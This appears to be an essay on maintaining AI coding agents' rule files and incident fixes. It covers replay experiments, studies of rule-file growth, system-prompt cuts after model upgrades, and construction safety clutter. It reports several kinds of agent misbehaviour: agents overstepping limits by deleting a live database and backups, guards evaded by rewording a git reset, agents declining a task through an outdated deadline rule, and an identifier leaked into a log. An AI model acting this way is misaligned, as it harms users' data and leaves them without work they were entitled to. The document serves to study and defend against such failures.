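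He also tested whether a model could find such statements by reading the repository. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 statements known to be out of date, and three audits together found 30. At least 93% of the problems listed in each report were real. In a test with planted errors, the models found 80% of the broken file paths but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script did. An audit is therefore an easy way to find some outdated rules, but an audit that finds no problems doesn't show that the remaining rules are current.

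### Replaying failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures, including some mentioned earlier. The table gives the full results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made three attempts in each of two copies of the repository, one with the fix and one without.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the number of skills out of date | Check before git accepts a change | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
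| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting an em-dash in a cover letter | Check before git accepts a change | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a git reset | Guard on shell commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a job would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the outdated skill count came back. It appeared in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs the agent completed with the check in place; the agent declined the third. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

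This is weak evidence for removing the other fixes, because no run in the em-dash and git tests reached the fix. The agent wrote no em-dashes for the check to catch, and it saved the notes before doing anything risky, so the guard had nothing to block. A written ban on em-dashes also stayed in both copies and may be why the agent avoided them. Only the log test removed a written rule and then put the agent in the situation the rule was written for. The idea that rules outlast the failures they were written to prevent therefore rests mainly on three runs with one rule missing.

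Older models provide a little more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 put an em-dash in 2 of 12 cover letters. The check caught one of those letters, and the other went into the repository because the check was absent. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote no em-dashes in 12 letters. The newer models may be better at avoiding them, but chance alone would put both em-dash letters among the older models' 12 about 24% of the time.

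The original failures also happened with Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity tool, so replays on Sonnet don't compare an old version of a model with its successor. A rebuilt task may also lack whatever triggered the original failure. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls his results exploratory. He is the only user of the system, and he wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures.

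The test of time estimates produced no results on Sonnet 5.5 because another old rule told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The agent read the current date from the computer's clock, which made the deadlines in the old copy look imminent, so it declined the task in all six runs. Sonnet 5 also declined all six times, but Sonnet 4.5 did the task every time. Anyone replaying an old incident should therefore set the clock back too.

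### Trouble caused by the fixes

Some of the fixes caused new failures. The guard on shell commands looked for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless edit to a document that quoted a forbidden command. The same false alarm happened again weeks later. The guard also missed a destructive git reset if the agent put an option between the words "git" and "reset".

A check for private information had a similar gap. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote that identifier into the log entry describing the removal, which the check didn't scan. Still, in 74 recorded sessions of ordinary work, the guard blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the repository's shared history. It is unknown how many of those commands would have done harm.

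One fix disrupted the agents' work more directly. To stop agents on his laptop from editing outdated copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a timer to fetch the latest files every few minutes. If an agent was working, the program set the agent's unfinished edits aside, fetched the files and put the edits back. It did this 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts between files. He eventually made the timer wait until no agent was active.

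The rules also kept growing. The main rule file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, so he added a check that limited its size. By the end of the study the file was down to 1,435 words, but much of the text had moved to other files. Across all the files, the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He cut them by about a third by hand, but they grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

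### Why rule files keep growing

The same pattern appears in public projects. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of rule files in 1,867 GitHub repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over the file's life. The median increase was only about 19%, because some fast-growing files pull the average up. The number of instructions fell in 27% of the repositories that had more than one version to compare.

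People add instructions much more often than they remove them. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 100 changes to agent instruction files and found that 66 added an instruction and 19 deleted one.

In Chakrabarti's data, 67% of instruction removals happened in rewrites, changes that deleted at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Among 52 files with a long enough history on both sides of a rewrite, the median file lost 73% of its instructions. It then grew by 4.8% with each change, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

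Developers sometimes restore deleted instructions. Of the instructions they restored, 60% had been removed in a rewrite. Rewrites account for a similar share of all removals, so this doesn't show that people make worse choices about what to delete in a rewrite than when they delete one line at a time.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. The "deletion hazard" is the chance that someone deletes an instruction at the next change to its file, given that it has survived so far. In plain words, the formula is

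chance of deletion ≈ chance that someone still knows the reason × chance that the instruction is unnecessary

In the best-fitting version, the first factor halves about every three changes to the file, and the second stays at about 7%. An instruction then has a 5.8% chance of being deleted when it is one change old and a 0.8% chance when it is ten changes old. Because the chance keeps shrinking, about three quarters of instructions would never be deleted except in a rewrite.

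Someone who doesn't know why a rule exists can't easily find out by testing, because two rules may prevent the same failure, which then returns only if both are removed. To be certain, they would have to test every combination of rules. The median file in the study had 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations. Someone who knows that a rule exists because an agent once deleted a live volume only has to test for that failure.

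The argument is sound, but the deletion rate could fall for other reasons. People may keep old instructions because those are the ones that work. In that case the second factor is the one that falls with age, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Chakrabarti tested a related explanation, that some instructions are fragile from the start and disappear early, but it fitted the data worse.

People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. They may have remembered the reasons for their own instructions, or they may simply have felt freer to delete their own work. These histories offer little support for the paper's claim that files grow until agents stop functioning. Developers mentioned the file's length in 5% of the 1,018 messages they wrote to describe a rewrite, and they never said that the file had stopped working.

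### Does it help to record the reason?

Chakrabarti tested this in an artificial setting. One model wrote short texts that had to meet two or three hidden requirements, such as containing no commas. A second model, the maintainer, could add or delete instructions for the first, but it received only vague complaints, such as that the punctuation broke a rule. Each round used a fresh maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds, like a developer who inherits a rule file.

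In one condition, the maintainer attached a comment to every instruction. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, and the result that would prove the guess wrong. Later maintainers could read these comments, but software removed them before the writing model saw its instructions.

After 51 rounds, maintainers with comments had an average of 2.2 instructions, the same as in the original test, while those without comments had 6.6. The comments kept the list short without lowering quality, since both groups' texts met 44% of the hidden requirements.

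The comments might have worked just by giving the maintainer more to read. Chakrabarti tested this with a 15-round experiment in which some maintainers saw comments from other tasks, about different kinds of requirement.

| Comments available to the maintainer | Instructions above the necessary minimum |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Written, but never shown to later maintainers | 35.9% |
| Shuffled, from other tasks | −0.2% |
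| Its own task's comments | 12.7% |

The shuffled comments led to the shortest lists, but the resulting texts met a share of the requirements about five percentage points lower than with the right comments. Irrelevant reasons made the maintainers willing to delete instructions without helping them choose which ones. A rule file can therefore be short without being well maintained, and a wrong reason attached to a safety rule could lead someone to delete it when it still matters.

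The comment's format also seemed to matter. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when maintainers wrote a free narrative instead of filling in set fields, though Chakrabarti ran that comparison only once.

Mistaken deletions can take much longer to show up in incident prevention than in this setting, where the hidden requirements came up regularly and a maintainer that deleted a useful instruction would soon get a complaint. An operator who deletes a rule about live volumes might hear nothing for months and then lose a database. The requirements and the writing model also never changed in this setting. Even with comments, the texts met far fewer requirements than the 86% met with the original instructions.

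Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real rule files, using a model to reconstruct the reasons from each project's history. The files averaged 111 instructions. The projects' own rewrites had cut that to 27, while a model given the reconstructed reasons cut it to 92. Agents followed 42.1% of the relevant instructions with the original files, 37.5% with the projects' rewrites, and 44.2% with the model's pruned versions, so the model's pruning gained only about two points over the original files.

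Few projects record the reasons for their instructions. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the 1,867 repositories contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety instructions from automatic deletion.

### What a model upgrade does to a fix

A model upgrade can make a fix unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so engineers had the harness clear the context and start fresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

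A new model can also make written instructions unnecessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the text that Claude Code sent to the model before and after the move to Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Part of the reduction came from removing some quick corrections, apparently because the new model no longer needed them.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a much larger cut in 2026, removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and that its coding tests detected no drop in performance.

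An outside measurement broadly supports the figure. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports, from captured prompts, that the prompt Claude Code sent to Opus shrank from 2,686 words to 830, a cut of 69%. With the memory feature switched off, which removes the instructions about memory, the prompt was 514 words, a cut of 81%.

Some of the missing text was only moved. Anthropic put its directions for code review and checking work into skills that the agent loads when needed, and put other directions into tool descriptions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules had likewise moved to other files when he limited the size of the main one.

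Anthropic deleted some rules because they had become harmful. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default. This was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code. Instructions in different places had also started to contradict one another, with one asking for documentation and another forbidding comments. A rule can also become harmful without being edited. Given the deadline rule in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, Sonnet 4.5 kept working anyway, but the newer Sonnet models refused the task.

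*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) quotes similar advice from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores in a sample of its internal coding tests by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. Those savings came partly from removing repetition and examples, so they don't show that rules written after incidents had made the longer prompts worse.

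An upgrade can also create the need for a fix. OpenAI had to tell Codex not to mention goblins because GPT-5.5 did so more often than the previous model. A fix can become necessary again when an operator switches to a cheaper model. In Willison's interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team explains that only the most capable models get the shorter prompt, while older ones still get the full version. Product Compass found that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the rules against unnecessary comments and error handling. An operator who deletes a rule for every model because the best one no longer needs it may bring back the failure in smaller models.

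Neither company's results justify removing a safety rule. A coding evaluation measures whether the agent completes its tasks, and an agent that does could still delete the wrong database once in ten thousand sessions. Anthropic also kept a separate guard in place when it shortened its prompt. Wu says almost everyone at the company uses a mode in which a second model checks each proposed action before the harness runs it.

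### Safety clutter

Workplaces had this problem long before agents did. Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. According to the summary in *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), clutter builds up when organisations duplicate a safety activity, apply a rule outside the situation it was meant for, or specify simple precautions in too much detail. It stays because adding a rule is easier than removing one. Accidents create pressure to add rules, and hardly anything prompts people to remove them.

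Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and visited 11 building sites. They found that much of the safety clutter had once been a reasonable response to a real problem. After a serious accident, companies often imposed a requirement on everyone, including people whose work didn't involve the danger. One worker complained that after any accident, everybody had to retake training they had already done. A supervisor said one crew heard about the dangers of heat in three meetings on the same day. Some rules no longer served their purpose. A safety coordinator quoted in AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) described a policy that "does not match what we actually do now."

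This is similar enough to a rule file to be a useful warning. For example, an instruction to ask before every deletion, written after an agent deleted a live volume, also applies when an agent is clearing out temporary files. But the construction research relies on which activities workers and managers thought were useless. The researchers didn't measure whether removing an activity changed the number of injuries, and they warn that an organisation that removes too much may weaken its real protections.

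An operator of agents can test whether a rule is still needed by replaying a task without it as often as the budget allows. A building company can't test its safety meetings this way, because it can't repeat a month of work without them and count the injuries.

### How to remove a fix

Removal starts when someone writes the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version that made each rule necessary and a date for testing it again. With the reason and the trigger task added, the record for a rule written after the PocketOS deletion might look like this:

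- Rule: before deleting a volume, find out which environment uses it and wait for a person's approval.
- Reason: on 24 April 2026, an agent working in staging deleted the live database and its backups.
- Model and harness: Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor.
- Trigger task: repair a credential mismatch in staging, with a more powerful token in an unrelated file.
- Other fixes for the same failure: the guard on volume deletions.
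- Next test: when the model changes, or when Railway changes how deletion works.

The record should stay out of the agent's context. When Chakrabarti also showed the writing model the comments, the lists of instructions grew longer and compliance didn't improve. Making one person responsible for the file also helps. On the Claude Code team, nobody can change the system prompt without its owner's approval.

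After each upgrade, the operator can then go through the fixes one by one:

1. Replay the trigger task on the new model without the fix. In the test copy, also switch off any other fix for the same failure, because one may be hiding the need for another.
2. If the failure returns, replay the task with the fix as well, since the new model may not follow an instruction that the old one did.
3. If the failure doesn't return, run the near-negative cases with and without the fix to see whether it gets in the way of harmless work.
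4. Remove a written rule if the failure stays away and a repeat would be cheap to put right. Archive the rule with its record, and keep the regression case in the test suite in case a later model brings the failure back.
5. Keep a cheap guard or a narrow permission against severe harm, even after a long series of clean replays.

Testing can be inexpensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and used about $3.55 worth of tokens, or 12 cents each. At that price, 299 replays would cost about $35. Longer tasks would cost more, but for most written rules the expense is small compared with the harm from leaving a bad instruction in place for a year.

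Replays can't settle whether to remove a guard against a rare disaster. Suppose an agent without the guard would delete a live database once in 10,000 sessions, at a cost of $100,000, for an average loss of $10 per session. If the guard causes one false alarm per thousand sessions and each wastes $50 of somebody's time, it costs 5 cents per session, so the operator should keep it. It would take about 30,000 clean replays without the guard to show that the failure rate had fallen below one in 10,000. Even then, the guard would be worth keeping unless the rate was below one in two million.

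A guard that raises too many false alarms usually needs a narrower condition. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard needed one after it blocked a document for quoting a command. A guard should be removed when the danger is gone, for example when the agent no longer has any credential that can delete a live volume and a replay of the recorded request confirms that the hosting company refuses it.
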